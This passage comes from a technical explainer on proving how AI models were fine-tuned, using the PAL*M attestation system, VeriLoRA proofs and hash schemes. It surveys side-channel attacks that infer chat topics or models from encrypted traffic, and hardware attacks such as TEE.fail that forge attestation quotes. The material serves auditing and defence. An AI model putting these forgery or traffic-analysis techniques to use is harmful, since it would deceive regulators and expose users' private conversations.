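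A method can check a computation reliably without being zero-knowledge. VeriLoRA relies on *sumcheck*, a procedure that reduces a claim about a huge matrix calculation to the values of a few formulas at a random point. Each value is a weighted sum of all the entries in a matrix, and the verifier knows the weights. In plain sumcheck, the prover reveals these values. One value is far too little to reconstruct a matrix with millions of entries, but a verifier who suspects that the provider used a particular public model can compute the same sum from that model and compare the two. VeriLoRA prevents this by keeping the values behind hiding commitments.

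According to Liao, Wang and colleagues, VeriLoRA's proofs hide the base weights, the LoRA matrices and their updates, the intermediate values and the training data. The verifier still needs the architecture to know which equations to test. Anyone can also count the training steps, because VeriLoRA produces proofs for each one. The size of the commitments grows with the model, from 136 megabytes for one with 3 billion weights to 233 megabytes for one with 13 billion, and it was different for each of the six models tested. A provider could hide the true number of steps by adding dummy ones, but proving a thousand of them would take about 34 hours, even for the smallest model with one training example per step.

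The simulator also receives the public statement. If the statement includes a plain hash of a yes-or-no answer, the insurer can guess the answer from the hash, however good the proof is.

### Secrets in true statements

Even when a proof works as intended, the statement it proves can reveal sensitive information. Suppose a hospital proves that 412 of its 1,000 records belong to patients with HIV. A week later it adds one patient and proves that the figure is now 413 of 1,001. Anyone who knows who joined that week can tell that the new patient has HIV. Summaries that combine attributes such as age, sex and condition are riskier still, since there may be only one 97-year-old woman with a given condition.

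Rounding both figures to 41% would hide the change in this case, but rounding fails when a new record pushes the figure over a rounding boundary. *Differential privacy* is more systematic. It adds enough random noise that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any published result only slightly. The enclave could add the noise and attest that it did so. Each further answer still reveals a little more, so the hospital has to limit the total number of questions. Systems such as ZkAudit that let auditors ask for any function of the data also need limits, because an unrestricted auditor could ask whether a named person is in the dataset.

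Test scores raise a similar problem if the verifier chooses the test. If the test set has only one question, the score reveals whether the model got it right. If a model does much better on one group of records than on similar records, it probably trained on that group. A provider can reduce the risk by agreeing on the test sets in advance and refusing very small ones.

The model's answers may be the largest leak. A customer who collects enough of them can train an imitation of the model, and a model sometimes recites text from its training data. Evidence can make recitation more harmful. A patient's record in a chatbot's answer might be invented, but an attestation that the answer came from a model fine-tuned on the hospital's dataset gives readers good reason to think the record is real.

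### Timing and message length

Anyone who requests a fine-tuning job and waits for the evidence learns roughly how long the job took, and may be able to estimate the number of records from that. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model took about 0.31 seconds per record, so a 26-minute job on the same hardware and settings would have used about 5,000 records. Hashing time can also leak information about the records. Chantasantitam and colleagues tried a variant of the order-independent hash that cut hashing time by 47%, but its speed depends on the records' contents, so they consider it suitable only for public datasets.

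Chat services also leak information through response times. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) explains that some services keep the results of processing recent prompts, so they respond faster to a new prompt that begins the same way. A customer can test a guess at someone else's prompt by sending it and timing the reply, much as the insurer could test a guess against a hash.

Most of the measurements concern people who watch a chat's encrypted traffic, such as an internet provider or an employer. A regulator or an auditor with access to the network could do the same. Encryption conceals what a message says but barely changes its length:

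size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

Many services send an answer one token at a time. If each packet carries one token, an observer can find each token's length by subtracting the constant overhead from the packet's size. *NetEcho* (2025) uses these lengths to recover the text of conversations. An observer learns only the combined length of tokens that share a packet.

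*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an observer could pick out conversations on one topic from encrypted traffic. McDonald and Bar Or sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. They then projected the results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. In that projection, the classifiers for 17 of the models could find at least a fifth of the money laundering conversations with no false alarms.

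That projection is uncertain. When the classifier has to find half of the target conversations, its precision (the share of flagged conversations that really are about money laundering) drops from 100% to 10.5% for four of the models. One false alarm among about 2,350 unrelated questions would produce this figure, so the test set probably contained about that many. A test of that size can't distinguish a false-alarm rate of zero from a rate of one in several thousand. If the true rate were 1 in 2,350, precision would be below 5% even when the classifier had to find only a fifth of the target conversations. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. The traffic clearly carries information about the topic, but using it for mass surveillance might produce mostly false alarms.

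Traffic can also reveal which model a provider runs, which the provider may want to keep secret. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models. Their classifier identified the right model about 96–98% of the time from packet sizes and timing alone. It could also distinguish a base model from a version further trained on science. Using only the reply traffic, it identified which of six kinds of task the user had set in 67% of cases, against 17% for random guessing. These were small open models on the researchers' own server, and accuracy fell to 92% when the classifier had to choose among 20 models. It chose only from models it was trained to recognize, whereas an observer of a commercial service would face models outside that list.

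Providers can make the pattern harder to recognize. After McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding text of random length to each piece of a streamed answer. In a test on one model, this reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining risk is probably no longer practical to exploit with current methods. Sending fake packets among the real ones had a similar effect on another model, but it typically doubles or triples the traffic. Sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried, but one OpenAI model remained almost as vulnerable as before. Grouping also makes the text appear less smoothly.

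## How does trusted hardware produce the evidence?

PAL\*M's evidence comes from an Intel server processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel calls the protected machine a *trust domain*. The server's owner still controls the *hypervisor*, the program that starts virtual machines and shares the hardware among them, but the processor encrypts the trust domain's memory and prevents the hypervisor from reading or altering it. A trust domain can run ordinary Linux, so Chantasantitam and colleagues could use standard training software without rewriting it.

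### From request to signed quote

The hypervisor first selects a disk image that contains the operating system and PAL\*M's programs. The TDX module, Intel software that supervises trust domains, hashes this image and starts it. The hypervisor also assigns the GPU to the trust domain. The server's owner could tap the connection between the trust domain and the GPU, so the two agree on secret keys and encrypt the data they exchange.

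The trust domain also needs to verify that the GPU is genuine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how the H100 makes this possible. NVIDIA burns a unique key into each chip during manufacture, and only a security processor on the chip can read it. The chip derives another key from built-in secrets like this one and uses it to sign a report on its own state. Gu and colleagues inferred much of this from patents and intercepted messages, because NVIDIA publishes few details. NVIDIA's patents and a talk by its staff give conflicting accounts of which part of the chip performs the attestation.

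Suppose the hospital from the earlier example now orders its LoRA fine-tuning. The job runs as follows:

1. The hospital, as initiator, sends the name of the operation, a challenge value, and the input files or their locations.
2. The hypervisor saves the files on an ordinary, unprotected disk.
3. PAL\*M's program reads the files into the trust domain and hashes them there.
4. The program runs the fine-tuning, mostly on the GPU.
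5. It hashes the new weights and obtains the GPU's signed report.
6. It passes the operation's name, the challenge and all the measurements to the TDX module. The processor puts them in a report, together with the hashes of the disk image and of the TDX module, and adds an authentication code computed with a key that no software can read.
7. The hypervisor carries the report to the *quoting enclave*, a small Intel program with its own protected memory. The enclave checks the authentication code and signs the contents. Intel calls the signed result a *quote*.
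8. The provider returns the quote to the hospital, which can pass it to a regulator.

Step 7 is necessary because the authentication code is useful only on the machine that made it, whereas anyone with the right public key can check the quote's signature. The hypervisor passes the report to the enclave, but the enclave would detect any change. Producing the quote and the GPU's report took 0.7 to 1.6 seconds in the tests.

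### What each check rules out

The regulator makes several checks, each of which defeats a different kind of cheating.

| The regulator checks that | Otherwise the provider could |
|---|---|
| the signature came from a genuine quoting enclave | write or alter the quote itself |
| the challenge value is the expected one | submit the quote from an old job |
| the hashes of the disk image and TDX module match approved versions | run a program that reports false measurements |
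| the GPU's report is present and shows approved firmware in confidential mode | use an unprotected or modified GPU |
| the input hashes match the reference values | train on other data or start from another model |
| the output hash matches the model or answer in question | substitute a different one |

Intel and NVIDIA supply the reference values for their own products. In the prototype, an online NVIDIA service checks the GPU's report. The regulator also needs an approved hash of the disk image from someone who has examined PAL\*M's code.

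The image's hash describes the software at startup, so it stays the same if an attacker later exploits a bug to corrupt the weights in memory. *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, a University of Waterloo thesis that covers PAL\*M, proposes a second system, EVOLVE, to address this. EVOLVE monitors a program's memory accesses while it runs and checks that only the right part of the program changes the output. So far the tests cover only a program that routes requests among small classifiers.

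The challenge value prevents replay. Suppose the provider fine-tunes properly in March, skips the work in September, and submits the March quote again. The enclave signed the challenge as part of the quote, so the provider cannot update it. A verifier normally sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and waits for a quote that contains it. Here the regulator may not appear until a year later, so Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend a timestamp instead.

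A timestamp is weaker evidence of a quote's age than a nonce, because the initiator supplies it and the protocol does not compare it with a trusted clock. A provider and a customer who collude could therefore enter any date they like. If the regulator instead publishes a new nonce every Monday, a quote containing this week's nonce cannot be older than Monday. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest published nonces only for single answers, but such nonces would also help with fine-tuning.

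### Hashing records from an untrusted disk

PAL\*M loads a small dataset into the trust domain's memory once, hashes it once, and then trains on that protected copy. Very large datasets have to stay on disk. The Hugging Face software that PAL\*M uses leaves them there by default and fetches each record when the training program requests it. This is called *memory mapping*, and it allows the swap mentioned earlier, in which the host changes a record after the program has hashed it.

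The program can prevent the swap by hashing each record as it arrives for training. But training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary hash depends on the order. Two runs on the same data would produce different hashes, and neither would match the value the ethics board recorded.

PAL\*M's order-independent hash, called a *multiset hash*, solves this because multiplication gives the same result in any order. The program multiplies together one number per record, and after each step it divides by a fixed prime and keeps only the remainder. Suppose the prime is 101 and three records have the hashes 7, 20 and 33:

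7 × 20 × 33 = 4,620 = 45 × 101 + 75

The multiset hash is 75. A program that reads the records in this order holds 7, then 39, then 75. If it starts with the third record, then reads the first and the second, it holds 33, then 29, then 75. Now suppose the server's owner alters the second record, so that its hash becomes 21:

7 × 21 × 33 = 4,851 = 48 × 101 + 3

The result is 3, so the regulator can see that something is wrong. The program needs to store only one number, however large the dataset is. With a prime as small as 101, a cheater could easily find false records whose hashes also multiply to 75. PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime, which makes such a search infeasible with known methods.

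Multiplication alone would let the server's owner rearrange the data. The owner could send record 3 when the program requests record 2, and record 2 when it requests record 3. The product would still leave a remainder of 75, but the owner would have chosen the order of training, which can affect the finished model, including how fairly it treats different groups. PAL\*M therefore joins each record to the index that the program requested before hashing it. In the example, 7, 20 and 33 would be the hashes of the records joined to their correct indices. After the swap, the program would hash record 3 with index 2 and record 2 with index 3. If these hashes were 58 and 91, the product would leave a remainder of 81 instead of 75.

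The multiset hash doesn't record the order in which the program requested the records. That order comes from the program's own random numbers, so the verifier has to trust that the program shuffled the data properly.

The method assumes that the program reads every record exactly once, so the result won't match if the program skips any, even for an innocent reason. Some training programs, for example, leave out the last few records when they don't fill a complete batch. Two full passes over the data would multiply every number in twice, giving 75 × 75 = 5,625, which leaves a remainder of 70. A verifier who knew that there were two passes could square the reference value and compare, although Chantasantitam and colleagues don't describe this. Squaring wouldn't help with a program that picks records at random and reads some more often than others.

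When a program reads only some of the records, they suggest a hash tree. The program hashes records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains. Checking one record among 52,000 takes about 16 hashes. A hash tree also exposes a false record as soon as it arrives, while a multiset hash shows only at the end of a run that something was wrong.

The provider needs a *binding proof*, the evidence for the measurement-binding statement, to connect the multiset hash to the ethics board's ordinary hash. A program in a trust domain reads the dataset, computes both hashes, joins them and hashes the joined value. This final hash goes into a quote. The regulator joins and hashes the board's hash and the multiset hash from the fine-tuning evidence in the same way, then checks that the result matches the one in the quote. The program has to compute both hashes from a single reading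 of the dataset, because otherwise the server's owner could supply different data for each.

Chantasantitam and colleagues produced a binding proof for 1% of BookCorpus, a collection of text from unpublished novels, in 337.5 seconds. At that rate, the whole collection would take about 9.4 hours, but the provider could reuse the proof for every later job on the same data.

### How much time the measurements add

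Chantasantitam and colleagues ran each test five times on one server with one H100, and compared the same job with and without PAL\*M's measurements. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-3-4B and Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini with LoRA on about 52,000 pairs of instructions and responses. They also trained GPT-2, an older model with 124 million weights, on BookCorpus. For evaluation, they used MMLU, the multiple-choice test described earlier, and 3,003 German–English translations. The percentages in the table are the share of the total time that PAL\*M added.

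| Job | Time without measurements, data on disk | Added, data in memory | Added, data on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 min | 0.19% | 1.40% |
| Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B | 362 min | 0.10% | 2.09% |
| Fine-tuning Phi-4-Mini | 168 min | 0.17% | 2.27% |
| Training GPT-2 | 401 min | 0.01% | 5.61% |
| MMLU, three models | 8–13 min | 0.9–2.5% | 7.7–11.2% |
| Translation, three models | 118–241 min | 0.1–0.4% | 0.2–0.5% |
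| Attribute distribution, all of BookCorpus | 332 min | 0.02% | 42.5% |
| Preprocessing, 1% of BookCorpus | 4 min | 0.4% | 37.6% |

The percentages in the last two rows understate the overhead because they are shares of the run with measurements, which takes longer. Compared with the job without measurements, computing the attribute distribution took 74% longer and preprocessing took 60% longer. For fine-tuning, the choice of denominator makes almost no difference.

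Nearly all the variation in the last column has one cause. Adding a record to the multiset hash took between 2.3 and 2.6 milliseconds in every job, so the measurements matter most when the job itself does little with each record. Dividing the times without measurements by the number of records gives about 300 milliseconds per record for fine-tuning Llama, 42 for training GPT-2 and 17 for the MMLU test on Llama. For GPT-2, 2.4 milliseconds of hashing on top of 42 milliseconds of training comes to about 5.5% of the total, close to the measured 5.6%. (Chantasantitam and colleagues list 40.5 milliseconds per record for the MMLU test, but that would make the test more than twice as long as the one they timed.)

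Each of eight parallel workers took about 2.2 milliseconds per record to compute the attribute distribution, less than the hashing took. Overlapping some of the hashing with other work cut the job's total time by more than half.

Hashing the models also adds a fixed amount of time. When the data were in memory, PAL\*M spent 29 seconds on measurements while fine-tuning Llama, whose weights take up 15 gigabytes. That is negligible in a job of more than four hours, but it matters somewhat for quantization, which takes minutes, and a great deal for a single answer.

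None of these experiments needed the multiset hash. Even all of BookCorpus took up at most 5.5 of the trust domain's 128 gigabytes of memory. Memory mapping reduced the dataset's share of memory during fine-tuning from about 87 megabytes to 4, which hardly matters on such a server. The hospital could load its records into memory with about 0.2% overhead. The tests show that the multiset hash's overhead is acceptable for training, but they don't show how well it works with an 800-gigabyte dataset, where reading from disk might itself be slow.

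### The cost of the protected environment

In all these tests, even the job without measurements ran inside a trust domain with the GPU in confidential mode, so the percentages leave out the overhead of the protection itself. For that, Chantasantitam and colleagues cite *Confidential LLM Inference*, in which Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 with and without trusted hardware. TDX reduced the speed by about 5–11% when the model ran on an Intel processor alone. Confidential mode on an H100 reduced it by 4–8%. But that H100 was attached to an AMD processor, so the test didn't cover PAL\*M's combination of chips. Chrapek and colleagues also measured only inference, and point out that training moves much more data between processor and GPU.

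Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) measured a larger slowdown in a later test, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They rented a machine with an H100 and TDX from Google and sent requests to two models at a steady rate. Confidential mode reduced tokens per second by 15% for Mistral-7B and 17% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. (Wang and colleagues give 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower speed.) Requests took 21% and 27% longer on average. The researchers did not trace the cause of the slowdown.

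Software settings may account for much of the disagreement. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested the B200, a newer NVIDIA chip. They found that each piece of work the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, because the processor and GPU encrypt the commands. Widely used software for running language models sends about 185 pieces of work per step of text generation, which adds 2.3 milliseconds. In one test, this increased the time per step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds.

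The remedy is to bundle the commands. In a simplified simulation of text generation, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long when the program sent commands one by one, but only 4% longer when it sent them in a single bundle. With this and other adjustments, Asad and Grunseid reduced the loss of speed on real models to 1–3%, compared with 34–39% for one standard program without the adjustments. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but they ran each comparison on the same machine and also published the unfavourable results.

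Confidential mode also slows the transfer of a model onto the GPU, from 51.6 gigabytes per second to 3.5 in one test. At those speeds, loading 15 gigabytes of weights would take about four seconds instead of 0.3. The delay is unimportant if it happens once per job, but it matters more to a service that keeps swapping models. For that kind of use, *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) found faster swapping and higher throughput without confidential mode.

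The slowdown has been largest for training on several GPUs, which constantly exchange results. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), training on four protected GPUs took 8.7 times as long as normal on average. Combining many small messages into fewer large ones reduced this to three times as long. The B200 can encrypt the direct links between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that training on eight protected B200s took 11–13% longer than normal in two configurations and 24% longer in a third, which used 8-bit numbers.

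None of these studies measured LoRA fine-tuning on a single protected H100. Based on the inference results for that chip, a provider might expect the protection to add 5% to 20% overhead. That is much more than PAL\*M's own measurements would add, but some providers already accept it to keep their customers' data confidential.

### What the formal verification covers

Chantasantitam and colleagues used Tamarin, the attack-searching program described earlier, to check the protocol against an attacker who controls the hypervisor, the disk and the network. They set six goals:

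1. The secret keys, and any outputs marked as private, remain secret.
2. A verifier accepts a quote only if the disk image it names was really installed.
3. The quoting enclave signed every quote that a verifier accepts.
4. The enclave checked the report's authentication code before signing.
5. The output came from running the named operation on the stated inputs.
6. The program loaded those inputs into protected memory.

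Tamarin proved the lemmas in all four modelled cases, which paired a dataset in memory or on disk with public or private output. Each case took between 2 and 89 seconds.

The proofs assume that Intel's components work as described and that hashes and signatures are perfect. The formal model treats the trust domain and its GPU as a single unit, so it doesn't cover an attempt to replace the GPU during a job. It also leaves out physical attacks and leaks through timing or power use. It represents the operation itself as an abstract function that always gives the same output for the same inputs, so Tamarin didn't check PAL\*M's Python code or the training program.

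Detecting replay is not among the six goals either. Chantasantitam and colleagues argue reasonably that a verifier would notice an old challenge value, but they did not prove this in Tamarin.

For data on disk, the Tamarin proof also required the assumption that two runs with the same multiset hash read the same records in the same order. This is plausible in the formal model, where the program always requests records 1, 2, 3 and so on. It does not hold in real training, where the purpose of the hash is to give the same result for different orders.

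A separate proof, done by hand, covers records read in random order. If a dishonest disk returned a false record for some index and the final hash still matched the reference value, the true dataset and the records received would be two different collections with the same multiset hash. Cheating this way would therefore require finding such a pair, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

### Two related systems

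*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), from Intel Labs, focuses on a model's history. A program running inside a trust domain monitors each stage of the model's production, such as data processing or fine-tuning. After each stage, it signs a record containing hashes of the inputs and outputs. Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to the original data. The records go into a *transparency log*, a public list that the operator can add to but cannot remove entries from without being noticed.

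Atlas increased training time by less than 8% in preliminary tests, which included fine-tuning BERT, a small language model. But its protection does not cover GPUs, and because it hashes whole files, someone could alter a file on disk between the hashing and the training. PAL\*M fixes both problems but has no log. An initiator could publish PAL\*M's quotes in a log like Atlas's, so that a regulator could follow a model's history without collecting the quotes one by one.

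In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that tests a model without revealing its weights to the auditor or the test questions to the provider, which could otherwise train the model on them. An enclave creates a pair of encryption keys and attests to the public one. The provider and the auditor check this attestation, and each encrypts its files so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave runs the test and publishes a single overall result, together with hashes of the model and the test. Another enclave can later answer users' questions. It loads a model only if its hash matches that of the audited one, and it attaches an attestation to each answer that links the answer to the audit.

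The prototype ran on an Amazon system that couldn't use a GPU, so Schnabl and colleagues had to use a version of Llama-3.1-8B compressed to four bits per weight. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit version on an unprotected GPU, and scored 51.4% on MMLU instead of 58.9%. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The paper's summary lists the enclave's cost as 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the second figure actually compares an ordinary processor with a GPU.

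PAL\*M ran the MMLU test on the uncompressed Llama model in less than nine minutes because it could use a protected GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that their system would still have about a fivefold overhead with protected GPUs, which looks pessimistic compared with the 15–17% loss of speed that Wang and colleagues measured.

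## How far can evidence from trusted hardware be believed?

Chip makers promote trusted execution environments mainly to people who rent computers. In the usual arrangement, as Schneier (2025) describes it in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, a cloud company such as Microsoft runs the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel secures it, and a customer controls the data. The customer wants protection from the cloud company, which has little to gain from attacking its customers.

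A model provider that has to prove how it fine-tuned a model may own the server that produces the evidence. It can open the server's case at any time, and if it skipped the training, it would gain from false evidence. A cloud customer can mostly disregard attacks that need physical access, but a verifier in this situation can't.

### What the verifier takes on trust

Chantasantitam and colleagues require that their system, PAL\*M, prevent a malicious prover from generating false attestations. They exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the memory or swapping the GPU. They also exclude side channels, which are leaks through, for example, timing or power use, because they regard the defences as a separate subject. A malicious provider that owns its server has physical access to it, so PAL\*M meets the requirement against it only if someone else guards the machine.

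Even then, the verifier has to trust Intel and NVIDIA to design their chips correctly, keep their signing keys safe and supply sound firmware. It also has to trust whoever examined the disk image. A failure by any one of them can make the evidence worthless.

Governments might also interfere. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual (a blockchain company that relies on trusted hardware), suggests that Intel and AMD probably keep root keys for every processor they ship. If so, a government could secretly order them to hand over the keys. The post concedes that this is speculative.

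### Attacks by someone who can open the server

TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025, is the most damaging result for PAL\*M's kind of evidence. *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) reports that an attacker needs control of the server's software, physical access to its memory, and equipment costing under $1,000. Earlier work put the equipment cost at around $170,000. According to the Ritual employee's post, the attack takes about 15 minutes.

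The attack extracts a key from a machine that Intel's checks rate as fully up to date, and the attacker can use it to sign TDX quotes with any contents. A provider with such a key could sign a quote containing the approved disk image's hash, this week's nonce, the hospital's dataset hash and the hash of a model that it never trained on that dataset. The quote would pass all of the regulator's checks, because they all depend on the signature.

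The GPU's report doesn't make up for a compromised processor. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it were their own. They then ran a chat interface for a language model without any hardware protection, and it still passed NVIDIA's check. The link between the processor's quote and the GPU's report depends on the processor, so breaking Intel's part was enough, even though the quote and the report come from different manufacturers.

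Neither Intel nor AMD, whose processors are also vulnerable, treats this as a defect. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three affected lines of server processor and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't repair current processors with an update. They trace the problem to Intel's move from personal computers to servers, when it gave up some protection to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A 15-gigabyte model would not have fit in the older design's encrypted memory.

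A second attack of this kind followed in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, cheap device that an attacker can fit inside a server in minutes. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the attacker must also control the server. The attack can interfere with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors, and it can forge attestations on Intel's. Unlike the TEE.fail equipment, the device lets the memory run at full speed, so the attack is harder to notice.

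### Attacks through software

Other attacks require only control of the host's software, which PAL\*M assumes its adversary has. In August 2026, Google Cloud warned in its *Security bulletins* of flaws in TDX firmware that could let a malicious host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. Intel (2026) rated the flaws in its TDX module as high severity and released updates, which Google installed on its own servers.

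Moving PAL\*M to AMD's equivalent technology, SEV-SNP, would not avoid the problem. XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) shows that malicious host software can read and change a protected virtual machine's memory on AMD processors, or forge its attestation, without physical access. In April, Google had fixed an earlier AMD firmware flaw with similar consequences. *SKYFALL*, a later attack, lets privileged software extract data from protected virtual machines, and AMD has assigned it a vulnerability number.

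Some attacks threaten only secrecy. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research showing that a malicious host can infer sensitive data from a protected machine by watching how the machine uses shared parts of the processor. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its guidance on writing software, which makes whoever wrote the training program and its libraries responsible for prevention. A hospital's records could leak to the provider this way even if the statement about the fine-tuning was true.

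Software flaws are less serious than TEE.fail in that the manufacturer can usually repair them. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* explains that a verifier can compare a machine's report with a signed reference and reject the evidence if the machine lacks the repair. But this helps only after someone has found the flaw. If the provider fine-tuned a model in March and Intel announced a flaw in August, the March quote would still have a valid signature. The quote includes firmware version numbers, so a regulator who reads it a year later should compare them with the flaws known by then. If the version was vulnerable, the provider may have to repeat the job.

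### Changes after the program starts

An attestation quote describes the software only as it was at startup. In *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026), Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning libraries, including PyTorch, have had flaws that attackers can exploit at run time. An attacker could use such a flaw to corrupt the model's weights or to send a customer's question to a cheaper model.

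A dishonest provider may not need to open the server to do this, since it supplies some of the input files. If the approved disk image contains a flawed file loader, the provider could submit a malicious file as its "secret base model" and take control of the program. The quote would still contain the correct hash of the disk image. It would also contain the malicious file's hash, but nobody outside the company would recognise that hash.

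EVOLVE, the monitoring system from the Waterloo thesis *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, addresses part of this problem. Before the program runs, a modified compiler reroutes nearly all its memory writes through a monitor, along with every function call whose destination the program picks as it runs. The monitor is part of the trust domain's startup firmware, so the quote covers it. It keeps four flags, which record whether:

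1. the requested operation started;
2. it finished;
3. every monitored write was permitted;
4. every monitored call was permitted.

A write breaks the rules if it changes the input or the monitor's records, or if it changes the output and comes from any code except the requested operation. The attestation includes the four flags, the input and the output, and the verifier accepts the result only if every flag equals 1. Chantasantitam and colleagues proved mathematically that the individual checks are correct, but they did not prove that the monitor as a whole is correct.

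These rules don't explicitly forbid changes to the model's weights. Under the rules as the paper describes them, if an attacker used a bug to alter the weights, all four flags would stay at 1 unless the program kept the weights in read-only memory. EVOLVE therefore gives stronger evidence that the right code produced an answer than that the code used the right model.

Monitoring adds about half a microsecond to each write. With EVOLVE, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks, and 3.73 times as long in the worst case. The added time never exceeded two milliseconds per request, but the largest model was only 29 megabytes. At half a microsecond per write, monitoring would add about 16 minutes to a program that copied 15 gigabytes of weights eight bytes at a time.

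EVOLVE can't yet protect a job like the hospital's because it doesn't work with a full operating system, which NVIDIA's drivers need, and it can't observe what a GPU writes to its own memory. *WarpGuard* (2026) works towards run-time attestation that covers both processor and GPU. EVOLVE also excludes physical attacks, and an owner who could forge quotes could set the four flags to 1.

### Putting the machine in someone else's hands

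Current processors can't withstand attacks by a determined owner, so the most promising remedy is to keep the owner away from the machine. Intel (2025) advises anyone who relies on an attestation to find out how well the machine is physically protected. Large data centres have guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. As the Ritual employee argues in their post, an attack on the hardware there would probably involve several people and leave traces. However, an insider with 15 minutes alone might be able to carry one out.

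An ordinary attestation doesn't show the verifier where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a second signature that does. The system uses a trusted platform module, a chip that records what software starts on a machine, and assumes that the cloud company issues a certificate for the chip. It links the module's record to the TDX quote so that a provider can't combine a quote from a server in its own basement with a certificate from a guarded data centre. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on TDX servers at Google Cloud.

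The scheme assumes that the cloud company has no stake in the result and that attacking its own servers would damage its reputation by more than it could gain. This is reasonable for a start-up that rents servers from Google, but much less so when Google has to prove something about its own models in its own data centres, because the custodian and the prover are then the same company.

Intel has published a more general mechanism, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a server's operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. The verifier can match that processor to an identifier in the quote. Any hosting company could sign such a statement, but according to the Ritual employee's post, the necessary tools had not yet been released. The signature proves who has the server, which is useful only if the verifier trusts that company to guard it, so a provider's signature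 for its own server adds almost nothing.

Custody also has to begin before anyone extracts a key. Someone who has extracted one can remove their equipment and keep using the key, so seals and cameras installed afterwards would detect nothing. Intel's mechanism allows a custodian to deal with an earlier theft, because a factory reset gives the processor a new identifier and endorsements of the old one no longer apply. An independent custodian could take over the server, reset it, seal the case and only then endorse it. If a seal later broke, the custodian could withdraw the endorsement. Without such a custodian, revocation is weak, because Intel can't revoke a stolen key that it doesn't know about, and a cheating provider wouldn't report the theft.

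Location also matters to customers who send data. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that begin with an attestation. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. A hospital could check a genuine server and then encrypt its records for a different one. The flaw affected services in use, including one that Meta uses for WhatsApp.

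A verifier can also ask for evidence that doesn't depend on a single machine. If three operators run the same job and one is honest, a false result from either of the others won't match the honest one. This works only if the job gives identical results every time, which fine-tuning often doesn't. It also weakens secrecy, because each operator's machine holds the weights and the records. Cryptographic proofs don't rely on trusted hardware, but they require much more computation.

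### What survives an owner with physical access

The table compares a provider that keeps the server on its own premises with one that rents from an independent data centre. It assumes that the first provider is willing to attack the hardware but the data centre is not.

| Claim | Provider holds the server | Independent data centre holds it |
|---|---|---|
| This file is the one whose hash the provider published earlier | Survives, because it needs no trusted hardware | Survives |
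| The verifier can't read the provider's weights | Survives, because the verifier receives only hashes | Survives |
| The provider can't read the hospital's records | Fails | Survives if the firmware is sound, the program leaks nothing and the records reach the right machine |
| The named program made this model from these inputs | Depends on the provider's honesty | Survives if the firmware is sound and nobody exploited a bug during the run |

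PAL\*M was designed to support the claim in the last row. On the provider's own server, the evidence still protects against outside hackers and employees who can't get at the hardware. It also catches honest mistakes, such as training on the wrong version of a dataset. A provider that wants to lie has to attack its own server, which is riskier than editing a log file and harder to explain afterwards. Few providers would spend $1,000 and risk a fraud charge to skip one four-hour job on a single GPU. But a stolen key can sign evidence for any number of jobs, so a large provider with many customers has the most to gain from an attack.

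## Can fine-tuning be proved with cryptography alone?

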